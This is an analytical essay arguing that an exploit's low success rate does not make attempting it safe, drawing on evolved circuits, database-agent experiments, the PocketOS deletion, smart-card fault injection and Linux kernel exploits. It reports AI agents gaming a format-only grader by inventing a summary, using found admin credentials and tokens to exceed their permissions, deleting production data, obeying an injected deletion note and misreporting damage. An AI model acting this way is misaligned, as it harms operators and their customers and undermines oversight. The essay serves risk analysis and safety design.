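# Harm from failed and partial boundary-crossing attempts by optimizers

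## Boundaries, rare couplings and the argument from brittleness

An optimizer is any process that searches for actions or designs that score well on a goal. Examples include a trained AI agent working on a task, a human attacker looking for a way into a company's network, and an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds candidate designs on a computer and keeps the better ones. Each has a domain, the part of the world in which other people intend it to act. The domain ends at a boundary, where interactions with the rest of the world are either weak enough to ignore in ordinary use or blocked by designers. An office wall is a boundary for heat because little heat gets through it, while a password is a boundary that designers added to keep strangers out.

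Few boundaries are complete. A coupling is any way in which the state of one system affects another, and there are usually more couplings than designers take into account. For example, a processor warms the air around it, and a long wire picks up stray radio signals. An exploit is a plan that works only by using a coupling or flaw that the designers neglected. A boundary-crossing attempt is an action that would, if it worked, give an optimizer effects outside its domain. Many such attempts fail because the couplings they need are faint or easy to disturb. Whether their frequent failure is a good reason not to worry about them depends on why boundaries hold.

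### Simon's building

Engineers and scientists can treat one part of the world on its own because much of the world is near-decomposable, meaning that things within a part interact strongly with each other but only weakly with things in other parts. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which explains it with a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures differ widely between cubicles. Several hours later, the cubicles within any one room are at nearly the same temperature, though one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days, almost the whole building is at one temperature.

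Simon writes rᵢⱼ for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. The coefficient is zero if the two share no wall, large if they share a partition, and small but not zero if a room wall stands between them. Arranged in a matrix, room by room, the large coefficients fill square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some bound ε. If all the cubicles hold the same amount of air, and the units suit, the temperatures follow

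dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ),

and the gap between two bodies with coupling r shrinks as e^(−2rt). Some invented numbers give a feel for it. Let a partition have r = 1 per hour and a room wall r = 0.02. After three hours the gap between two neighbouring cubicles is down to a quarter of one per cent of what it was, while the gap between two rooms still stands at 89 per cent. After five days that gap too is below 1 per cent.

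Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Over the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon points out that very few conceivable systems would have this property, and fewer still for smaller values of ε. Yet such systems are common in nature and society, though not universal. In an economy, for example, household consumption is strongly linked to most industries, so it doesn't fit neatly within any one block.

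The small entries outside the blocks are the ones that matter for boundaries. Simon calls them weak but not negligible. Someone studying a single room for an afternoon sets them to zero, which is a sound approximation over that time and at ordinary temperatures. But the coefficient gives a flow *per degree*, so a furnace in the next room would push a noticeable amount of heat through the same wall. A sensitive enough instrument would also detect the small flow on a normal day. Calling a coupling weak enough to ignore is therefore a judgement about a range of conditions, and a search may well lead outside that range.

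### How a search arrives at the weak links

One reason is statistical. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) compares picking a number at random with picking the largest of many. A single draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000 (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% covers both tails). If p is that chance and n is the number of draws, the largest draw exceeds 4 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 96% for 100,000 draws. So if one design in 30,000 scores unusually well because of a coupling that the designers left out, a search through a few hundred thousand designs will very probably find it, though ordinary use of the system will hardly ever do so.

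Most searches also do better than random draws because they get feedback along the way. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Opening it blindly would take about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks faintly when it reaches the right setting, opening the safe takes only about five hundred. A weak coupling that improves the score a little can act like the click. The search keeps whatever produced the improvement and builds on it, even if nobody knew the coupling existed.

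For this to happen, an optimizer only has to rank candidates by results; it doesn't have to prefer strange solutions. A human designer also ranks candidates by results, but considers only those a human can understand, which mostly respect the usual division into parts.

### Thompson's circuit

The best-known demonstration, reported in Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. Thompson worked with a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could carry out a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set the behaviour of all hundred cells.

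The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the hundred cells together had to measure something about 100,000 times slower than any one of them, and many people thought this could not work.

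A genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm, designed the circuit, starting from fifty random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, fed in five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm made the other 49 from parents chosen with a bias towards high scorers, often splicing two strings together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each. Scoring took five seconds per circuit, and 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, took two to three weeks. The graded score mattered a good deal, since earlier runs had failed when the score registered only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold.

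No circuit in the first generation could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare stray spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson remarks that the waveforms in between would have seemed absurd to a digital designer. Logic gates are small groups of transistors, and they behave like logic only if the designer follows certain rules for connecting them. The algorithm worked without those rules and used whatever the transistors happened to do.

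Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path by which a signal could reach the output, which ruled out about half of the circuit. A program then froze cells at constant values one at a time, leaving each frozen if performance did not suffer. Thirty-two cells remained, and several of them had no connected path to the output. Freezing the ones in the top-left corner did slight harm, adding unwanted pulses or a short delay. Freezing another, at the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely, although the result of its logical operation was not connected to anything. These cells must have been affecting their neighbours by some route other than the wires, and Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. In Simon's terms, these couplings were small entries that every user of the chip sets to zero, but the circuit had come to depend on them.

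A person could hardly have designed such a thing on paper, because they would have had to track the equations for each piece of metal and silicon in the system at every stage. Thompson explains that human designers avoid this by breaking a system into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and doing the same again at the next level up. They build near-decomposable systems on purpose. An algorithm that tests its candidates on the physical chip does not need this restriction.

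### How brittle is brittle?

The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During evolution, the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C. The final circuit worked perfectly over that range, and at 31.2 °C it had a margin, with a steady output for any frequency above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt bulb, the output for the higher tone began to drop out for a small fraction of the time. He then cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and the output for the lower tone showed brief false pulses. These errors are to be expected, because the circuit had no clock and its timing depended on the resistance, capacitance and delay of its components, which all change with temperature.

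Moving the circuit had a similar effect. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

An exploit is brittle if it works only under narrow conditions, and so fails on most tries or after small changes. Thompson's circuit, the standard example, was less brittle than its reputation suggests. Thompson measured perfect operation over a ten-degree range and intermittent faults some way outside it. However, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes the circuit as working only at the temperature of the laboratory.

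Later experiments make a stronger case. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. At 62 °C the original shot up in frequency and then went dead, recovering once the chip had cooled. For comparison, the same researchers loaded an oscillator of their own design onto four such chips. It ran on all of them, at frequencies within about 6% of each other. The chips really do differ slightly, and the hand-made design tolerated differences that mostly killed the evolved one. (Thompson's own task has since had a replication on modern hardware, in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022).)

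In all these cases the neglected couplings lay within the chip, or between the chip and the temperature of the room. Other evolved circuits have coupled to equipment around them. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe an attempt to evolve oscillators from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Half of the twenty runs succeeded. Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators worked until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Nobody had intended any of this equipment to be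 part of the design problem. Bird and Layzell conclude that evolution without the usual design rules will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence a circuit's behaviour.

Trained AI models also exploit what their designers overlooked, though usually flaws in a task's rules rather than in a chip's physics. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of task, each of which offered some unwanted way to score well. Every frontier model tested used the unwanted way at least some of the time in most of the eight. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles and found one of the files empty. It read the scoring program, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement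 learning on reasoning problems (training that rewards successful answers), the rate of such behaviour rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. More reasoning effort on a given task raised the rate slightly. The researchers chose tasks in which the shortcut takes little skill, so the figures measure how often models exploit flaws that are easy to find and use, not how good they are at finding rare and delicate couplings.

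### The reassuring argument

From brittleness it seems a short way to the conclusion that boundaries are in decent shape. Put in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Crossing a boundary needs a neglected coupling or flaw.
2. Exploits of such couplings usually fail.
3. A failed attempt leaves the world roughly as it was.
4. An optimizer will seldom try what usually fails.
5. So the boundary is safe enough.

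Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because if the designers had taken the coupling into account, they would have blocked it or counted whatever lies behind it as part of the domain.

The evolved circuits support premise 2 with a qualification, because they generally work well on the chip and in the room where they evolved, and problems arise when those conditions change. The premise is therefore most plausible for an optimizer that cannot rehearse on the real target and must transfer an exploit from elsewhere or plan it from a model. Models tend to omit the couplings that such an exploit would depend on. When Layzell simulated one of the working oscillators, including all the stray capacitance expected in the physical circuit, the simulated version did not oscillate.

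The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, because premise 2 concerns only how often attempts succeed. To infer safety, one also has to know what failed attempts do (premise 3) and how many attempts there will be (premise 4). The circuit experiments don't settle either question. Thompson's algorithm went through thousands of generations of imperfect circuits, but no configuration could damage the chip, and the procedure had no option to skip an attempt.

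## Why "usually fails" does not mean "safe to attempt"

An attempt that usually fails is safe only if its failures do little harm, and the failure rate doesn't measure that harm. An exploit that fails 99 times in 100 may leave no trace on those 99 occasions, or it may break something on each of them.

Risk analysts routinely distinguish "usually fails" from "safe to attempt". *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. Knowing that an attempt is brittle supplies only one entry in these triplets, the likelihood of success.

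### Four outcomes

An attempt to cross a boundary can end in four ways. In a success, the optimizer reaches its goal. In a clean failure, it leaves every system as it was. In a damaging failure, it breaks, corrupts or halts something. In a partial crossing, it gains some access or effect outside its domain without reaching its goal. An attempt that both breaks something and gains access counts as whichever outcome accounts for more of the harm, so that the four probabilities add up to one.

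*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes an experiment in which most of these outcomes occurred. The researchers gave AI agents tasks on nine database systems, using small models that anyone can download. In some trials, the agent's account had limited permissions, and the researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. One task was to remove an old log, which the agent's account had no permission to do. In 127 of 288 trials, the agent tried to log in with a guessed administrator username. The databases rejected all of these attempts and nothing changed, so they were clean failures.

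On other tasks, agents came across the password in their query results in 106 trials. In 24 of those, they crossed the boundary successfully by using it, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own account could not make. An agent that obtains the password and gets no further has made a partial crossing, since it now has access it did not have before. A failed attempt can also do damage, as when an attack on an operating system's kernel, its innermost layer, misses its target and crashes the machine.

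To compare attempts, it helps to put the outcomes on one scale. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, multiplies the probability of an event by the damage it would do. Adding this up over the four outcomes gives the expected harm of a single attempt:

E(H) = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + p₄h₄.

Here p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of success, clean failure, damaging failure and partial crossing, and h₁ to h₄ are the harms from those outcomes. The harms include harm to anyone, whether or not the optimizer bears any of it. A clean failure does no harm by definition, so h₂ is zero.

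The following figures are invented, in arbitrary units of harm.

| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clean failure | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| Damaging failure | 15% | 20 | 3 |
| Partial crossing | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 15.5 |

This attempt fails 99% of the time, and four out of five failures do nothing. The expected harm is 15.5, and failures account for 5.5 of that, or about a third.

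Now suppose somebody strengthens the boundary so that success becomes ten times rarer, and the attempts that would have succeeded now fail cleanly. Success has a probability of 0.1% and contributes 1 instead of 10. Expected harm falls by more than half, to 6.5, and failures now account for 85% of it. But making success ten times rarer again would only reduce the total to 5.6, and even an exploit that never worked would have an expected harm of 5.5. Beyond some point, the only way to make the attempt much safer is to make its failures less harmful.

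The failure rate and the harm from success are not enough to calculate the expected harm. In the same example, the attempt fails 99% of the time and success would do 1,000 units of harm. If every failure is clean, as the reassuring argument assumes, the expected harm is 10 units. If every failure is a partial crossing that does 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 59.5 units.

An average also hides how large each possible loss is. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has the same expected harm as a certain loss of 10, but a company that could not survive losing 1,000 would rightly treat them differently. Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios shows the probability and size of each loss, so the average is best read alongside that list.

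### Reliability and safety vary separately

A thought experiment posted to a system safety mailing list, *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, compares a program that works 99% of the time but kills an average of 0.2 people per run with one that works 80% of the time and never hurts anyone. The post defines reliability as the extent to which software fulfils its specification, and safety as the extent to which it does not cause harm, so the second program is less reliable but safer.

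All four combinations occurred in the database experiment. Kaya and colleagues measured reliability with four simple control tasks, two that only read data and two that changed or deleted specific records. They measured harm by counting the trials in which protected records were still missing or altered after someone tried the database's own recovery methods. The percentages in the table run from the worst to the best of the four main models.

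| | No permanent loss | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Models completed most control tasks | Cassandra, default settings: 69–79% of control tasks; loss in 0 of 432 trials | PostgreSQL, default settings: 85–100% of control tasks; loss in 59 of 432 trials |
| Models failed most control tasks | Kafka, restricted permissions: 1–25% of control tasks; loss in 0 of 432 trials | Valkey, default settings: 15–33% of control tasks; loss in 57 of 432 trials |

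The agents destroyed protected records in 62 trials on Cassandra, and the data was recoverable because of the database's snapshots, not because the agents were especially careful. They emptied or dropped whole tables, and Cassandra takes a snapshot before either operation, so the researchers could restore everything within seconds. By default, PostgreSQL has no comparable way to undo a deletion once it is final. In 38 of the 59 PostgreSQL trials with a loss, the agent deleted only a backup copy of a table, often because the task told it to remove everything not on a list and the list omitted the backup.

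The clearest example is Kafka, which stores streams of messages. With default settings, agents caused permanent data loss in 49 of 432 trials. When the researchers withheld permission to delete messages or whole streams, the number fell to zero. The agents were still very bad at using Kafka, but their mistakes could do less damage. Luck played a small part in reaching zero, because two of the earlier losses came from writing new messages, which the restricted account could still do.

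These were ordinary tasks with hazards in them, few of the trials involved an exploit, and the models were much weaker than the best of 2026. The percentages are therefore limited evidence about attacks, but they still support the narrower point that a low success rate can occur with heavy losses or with none.

Safety engineers have long made this point. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson calls high reliability neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes that line and partly disputes it. It accepts that an operation can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable, but maintains that the two are still correlated. That is plausible for a factory, where much of the danger comes from equipment breaking down and managers want to avoid injuries. It is much less plausible for an exploit, where reliability means achieving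 the optimizer's goal. That goal may include nothing about other people's systems, so failing to achieve it is weak evidence that those systems are intact.

### When a more reliable exploit does less damage

An exploit can become less destructive as it becomes more reliable, because reliability often comes from knowing the target well enough to change exactly the right value and leave everything around it alone. An attacker without that knowledge has to use less precise methods, or try many values and see what happens.

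Valkey illustrates the blunt kind of failure. It keeps data in numbered databases, and every new connection starts in database 0. The researchers had put the live data there and the test data in database 1, and told the agents so. To clear the test data, an agent had to switch to database 1 and then empty it. In 38 of the 57 trials with a loss, the agent was working on the test data but never switched. It emptied database 0 in 23 of these trials and every database in the other 15. The 23 cases depended on the researchers' layout, but the other 15 would have been just as bad under any layout. Kaya and colleagues observe that an agent can write a destructive command even when it cannot write a precise one, since emptying a database takes no knowledge of what is in it.

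With the same invented figures, suppose the optimizer's goal is fairly harmless, such as a higher score on a test, so that success does 1 unit of harm instead of 1,000. At a success rate of 1%, the expected harm is 0.01 from successes and 5.5 from failures. If the success rate rises to 90% and the remaining failures divide up in the same proportions as before, successes contribute 0.9 and failures about 0.56. The total falls from 5.51 to about 1.46, so the exploit does nearly four times as much expected harm when it usually fails as when it usually works.

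With the original harm of 1,000, a 90% success rate would be a catastrophe. Greater reliability reduces only incidental damage, which does not serve the optimizer's goal.

Even incidental damage does not always fall as skill rises. On OpenSearch, a search engine that also stores data, the two models that could operate it well lost protected records in 27% of hazardous trials, compared with 6% for the two that could not. On MySQL, the figures were 28% and 7%. With only two models in each group, these differences may reflect the particular models as much as their skill. But a plausible explanation is that a clumsy agent may never reach the hazard. In one task, a customer-support note contained a hidden instruction to delete all cancelled orders. On the four database systems that use SQL, a standard query language, agents that read the note obeyed it 35–48% of the time. On Kafka, no agent managed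 to read it in 72 trials.

Whether skill reduces damage depends on when unskilled attempts fail. They are safer than skilled attempts if they stop before changing anything, but more dangerous if they carry out a crude version of the action.

### Failure of what?

An attempt's individual commands, its overall plan, and the goal behind the plan can fail separately. Every command can work even if the plan fails.

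Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer much as a person would. An agent may understand its task but slip, for instance by clicking Delete instead of Save. Or it may misread the task and competently do the wrong thing. In one example, a user asked for a new account with limited privileges. The agent concluded that this required changing the remote log-in settings for the whole machine, and it allowed password log-ins for everyone, which made the machine easier to attack.

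To find more cases, Jones and colleagues slightly reworded harmless tasks and refined the wording after watching what an agent did, keeping each request harmless and realistic for a user to make. On operating-system tasks, they got harmful behaviour out of Claude 4.5 Haiku with up to 72.5% of the rewordings they started from. That figure measures how often a search for unlucky wording succeeds, and the rate in ordinary use must be far lower. They expect slips to become rarer as agents grow more capable, but see no guarantee that misread tasks will.

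The order in which things fail also matters. In one invented plan, an agent guesses a password, which works 2% of the time, and then deletes a file, which works 99% of the time. In another, it deletes the file immediately, with the same 99% reliability, based on an assumption that is right 2% of the time. Both plans succeed in just under 2% of attempts. The file is still there whenever the first plan fails, but the second plan deletes it without succeeding in 97% of attempts.

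Evidence that an exploit "usually fails" is reassuring only if it fails early, as when a locked door stops someone with a bad plan before they have done anything. An unreliable plan can therefore be most harmful when its individual actions are reliable, because a tool that does whatever it is asked lets someone carry the plan out.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was supposed to be working in a separate staging system, where developers test changes, rather than in the live production system that customers depend on.

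PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the main account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. Deleting a volume required a token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give commands to a service. The agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorized deleting storage. In nine seconds, with one command and no request for confirmation, the agent deleted a volume that held both production data and the backups PocketOS relied on.

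When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

The command succeeded completely. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system treated it like any other. The plan still failed, because it was meant to repair something in staging and instead deleted the live data. Of the four outcomes, this was a damaging failure, even though every technical step worked. Nobody could have predicted it from statistics on how often deletion commands succeed.

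The deletion also harmed PocketOS's clients and their customers. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the records of their bookings were gone. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy of the database, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

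Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. So the permanent data loss was probably small, and most of the harm came from the days between the deletion and the recovery.

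Much of this account comes from Crane, an angry customer who had already contacted a lawyer. Railway confirms the command, the token and the recovery, but the agent's reasons are less certain. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of its own mistake, which is not entirely reliable. A language model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. Whatever the agent's reasons, the deletion was a damaging failure, because the task did not call for deleting the production database.

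Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, but other people blamed him. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an AI agent access to production code. Information Age reports similar criticism on social media, along with Crane's reply that the agent found the access itself and that he had not granted it. That reply is incomplete, because someone at PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane says he had no warning of how powerful the token was and complains that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process made the broadest token the easiest to create and did not make the right choice obvious.

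Railway's next change shows that an action can become much safer to attempt while its chance of success hardly changes. Until then, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but not one requested by a program. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to requests from programs (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). An agent with the same token and the same mistaken guess could still issue the deletion just as easily, but the customer would now have 48 hours to undo it.

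### What "safe to attempt" requires

An attempt is safe only if its failures are contained, reversible and easy to check, and leave nothing for later attempts to use. The expected harm from success must also be small, and brittleness helps reduce it by making success less likely.

All four conditions depend on the surroundings as much as on the exploit, so the same attempt may be safe in one place and reckless in another. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 695 documented incidents, similarly found that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends critically on how the agent is set up, not only on the model inside it.

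A failure is contained if it affects only what the optimizer's operators are entitled to put at risk. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Kiro, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to production, and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of how insurers might assess such losses, sets out what containment would have required in the PocketOS case. Production credentials, deletion commands and backups would have had to be out of the agent's reach or subject to independent approval, and Railway would have had to keep the backups where the same deletion could not affect them.

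An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state in time for it to matter, and it is easy to assume this wrongly. Kaya and colleagues started a provisional change, deleted a table, and then cancelled the change on four database systems. The table came back on PostgreSQL and SQLite. It did not on MySQL and MariaDB, which make a table deletion final at once, even in the middle of a provisional change. Recovery can also have a time limit. ClickHouse, which they also tested, lets users recover a deleted table for 480 seconds by default. That is plenty of time if a monitoring program raises the alarm, but too little if a person notices an hour later.

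Checking takes little effort if people can quickly find out that an attempt has failed and what it changed. PocketOS's data existed throughout those 30 hours, but nobody could tell Crane that, and his clients had to act as though it was lost. An agent's own report is a poor substitute for an independent check. Kaya and colleagues found that at least 149 of the 739 trials in which agents did damage ended without a usable account of it. In most of those, the agent ran out of turns before reporting anything, but at least 26 of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change.

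The remaining condition is that a failure leaves nothing for later attempts to use. This is the easiest condition to overlook because a system can look undamaged without meeting it. An agent may read an administrator's password without altering any records, but the next attempt can use that password. Restoring the data may not help either. As one of the mistakes they tested, Kaya and colleagues created a new administrator account. On MySQL and MariaDB, they then restored the application's data from a backup and replayed the log of later changes. This recovered all the protected records but did not remove the new account.

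## Damage to the system that is attacked

The reassuring argument rests on the assumption that a failed attempt leaves the world roughly as it was. This is a reasonable assumption for a wrong password, because the system checks the password against a stored record and refuses entry, and nothing changes except perhaps a line in a log. The database agents that guessed at administrator usernames failed in this way.

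These attempts do no damage when they fail because the system checks them before it changes anything. Many exploits get round the check by first disturbing something that several parts of a system share, such as a chip's power supply or a region of memory. The disturbance must have one precise effect. If it comes a little too late or lands in slightly the wrong place, the attacker gains nothing, but the voltage has still dropped or the memory has changed, and anything else that relied on it may go wrong.

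Attempts that rarely succeed can still cause damage often. Suppose, as an invented example, that a region of memory has room for 1,000 items. An attacker needs to change one of them, and running programs depend on 200 others. If each attempt changes an item at random, it succeeds 0.1% of the time and damages something 20% of the time. Ten times as much memory with the same contents would make both success and damage ten times rarer, so there would still be 200 damaging failures for every success. Better aim would lower that ratio.

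A disturbance can do harm without being aimed at anything. *SoK* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025), an introduction to attacks of this kind, mentions an electronic voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes because of a cosmic ray. One flipped bit in a stored count can add that many votes, since 4,096 is 2¹².

Researchers have measured the effects of failed attempts on smart cards, the Linux operating system and memory chips. They worked in laboratories, on targets they had chosen, and usually with exploits they expected to work. Their figures therefore show what an attempt can do to its target, but provide little evidence of how often such damage happens outside the laboratory.

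### Smart cards

Fault injection means briefly disturbing a chip, for instance through its supply voltage, to try to cause a useful error. Security laboratories do this to smart cards, the small computers in bank cards and transport passes, to find out whether a thief could do the same. The right disturbance is hard to find. Picek, Batina and colleagues count 2.2 million combinations of three settings in *Fault Injection with a new flavor*. Trying them all would take more than 600 hours, and they note that a test that long might affect the card.

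They instead searched with an optimizer called a memetic algorithm, which is a genetic algorithm like Thompson's with an added step that looks more closely at the space between nearby candidates. They aimed to make the PIN check go wrong on a card with no protection against such attacks.

The researchers sorted the outcomes into five classes. In a normal outcome, the card ignores the disturbance, so the attempt is a clean failure. In a reset the card restarts, and in a mute outcome it stops communicating. Both are damaging failures because they halt the card, although a restart may do very little harm. A success is a particular response that the card never gives in normal operation, and an inconclusive response is one that fits no other class.

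The table gives average results for three versions of the search. The two memetic versions differ only in how they measure the distance between candidates.

| Search | Normal | Reset or mute | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm that skips repeated candidates | 58.1% | 40.0% | 1.9% |
| Memetic algorithm, Euclidean distance | 55.3% | 41.9% | 2.8% |
| Memetic algorithm, Manhattan distance | 62.8% | 36.5% | 0.8% |

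(The three columns add up to 100%, leaving no share for inconclusive responses.) Roughly four in ten failures halted the card. The searches caused 15 to 47 resets or mute outcomes for every success. A single run could differ considerably from these averages. For example, one run of the Euclidean version had 21 successes in 250 attempts.

The search gave a normal outcome a score of 1, a reset or mute outcome 2, and a success 3. Picek and colleagues chose these scores because successes tend to lie between disturbances too weak to have any effect and disturbances strong enough to stop the card, so a halted card was a hint that a success might be close. The more successes a version had, the more often it halted the card, though three versions are too few to establish a pattern.

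This case counts against the assumption that failures are harmless. The algorithm's goal did not include damaging the card, but it still favored failures that caused damage over those that didn't, because they provided more information. Any optimizer that learns from its failures may do the same if the target reacts visibly only when something breaks.

A better search has far fewer failures for each success, even if a larger share of those failures halt the card. An earlier study, *Glitch it if you can* by Boix Carpi, Picek and colleagues, compared a genetic algorithm with three other methods on the same type of unprotected card. In its longest test, random search succeeded 11 times in 76,800 measurements, or nearly 7,000 failures for each success. The genetic algorithm succeeded 8 times in 2,560. The best method, which repeatedly narrowed its search to the most promising region, succeeded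 14 times in 1,192, or 84 failures for each success.

Boix Carpi and colleagues also tried two commercial cards with built-in countermeasures. None of the four methods succeeded on one of them, although the genetic algorithm alone made 7,868 measurements. Some of the failed attempts still made the card go mute, but a manufacturer may want a card to shut down when somebody tampers with it. The other card had the same countermeasures and had passed an independent security evaluation, yet the attacks on it succeeded 19 times in 1,812 measurements.

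The researchers kept several copies of each card because an attack can make a card malfunction permanently. A fault-injection search can therefore use up hardware, unlike Thompson's search, which could not harm its chip.

How often an attempt fails depends partly on how precisely the attacker can aim. Liu and colleagues put typical success rates at about 1.4% for disturbing the voltage or clock signal, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. A change in supply voltage reaches the whole chip, while a laser affects only a small area. Equipment for changing the voltage costs as little as $50, but a precise laser can cost more than $50,000. So the attacks most people can afford are also the most likely to disturb something other than their target. These figures are rough and each comes from a single source, and careful preparation can change them a great deal. Some experiments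 with clock signals succeeded 75% or even 100% of the time.

The experiments establish only that a large share of failed attempts reach the target and interrupt it. A card that restarts on a laboratory bench harms nobody, but in general the harm from an interruption depends on what the chip was doing at the time.

### The Linux kernel

Interruptions do more damage when the target is the kernel, because every program on a computer relies on it. The kernel keeps its working records in memory that its components share. A common type of exploit uses a programming mistake to overwrite one specific record. But other programs keep changing what is stored where, so the exploit may overwrite something else. If the kernel then detects that its records are in an impossible state, it stops the whole machine, which is known as a kernel panic. All running programs stop, and unsaved work is lost.

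The most detailed figures come from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Playing for K(H)eaps*. They collected public exploits for 17 real vulnerabilities and reintroduced the vulnerabilities into one version of Linux, running on virtual machines. They ran each exploit 5,000 times on an idle system and 5,000 times on a busy one, where a web-server test kept the processors about 81% occupied. They tested three versions of the exploits: one with no measures to improve reliability, the published exploit where a complete one existed, and one that combined the best measures they knew, including a new one they developed.

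A run counted as finished only if the exploit succeeded or the kernel panicked, so every failure in the results is a crash. The next table shows the share of finished runs that crashed the machine, averaged over the vulnerabilities.

| Version of the exploit | Idle system | Busy system |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (17 vulnerabilities) | 48% | 74% |
| Published (12 vulnerabilities) | 20% | 46% |
| Combined measures (17 vulnerabilities) | 3% | 15% |

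Across the idle and busy systems, the plain exploits succeeded 38.61% of the time and crashed the machine the other 61.39%. Zeng and colleagues report an average success rate of 54.30% for the published exploits, but that figure matches their results for the busy system alone. Including the idle system raises it to about 67%.

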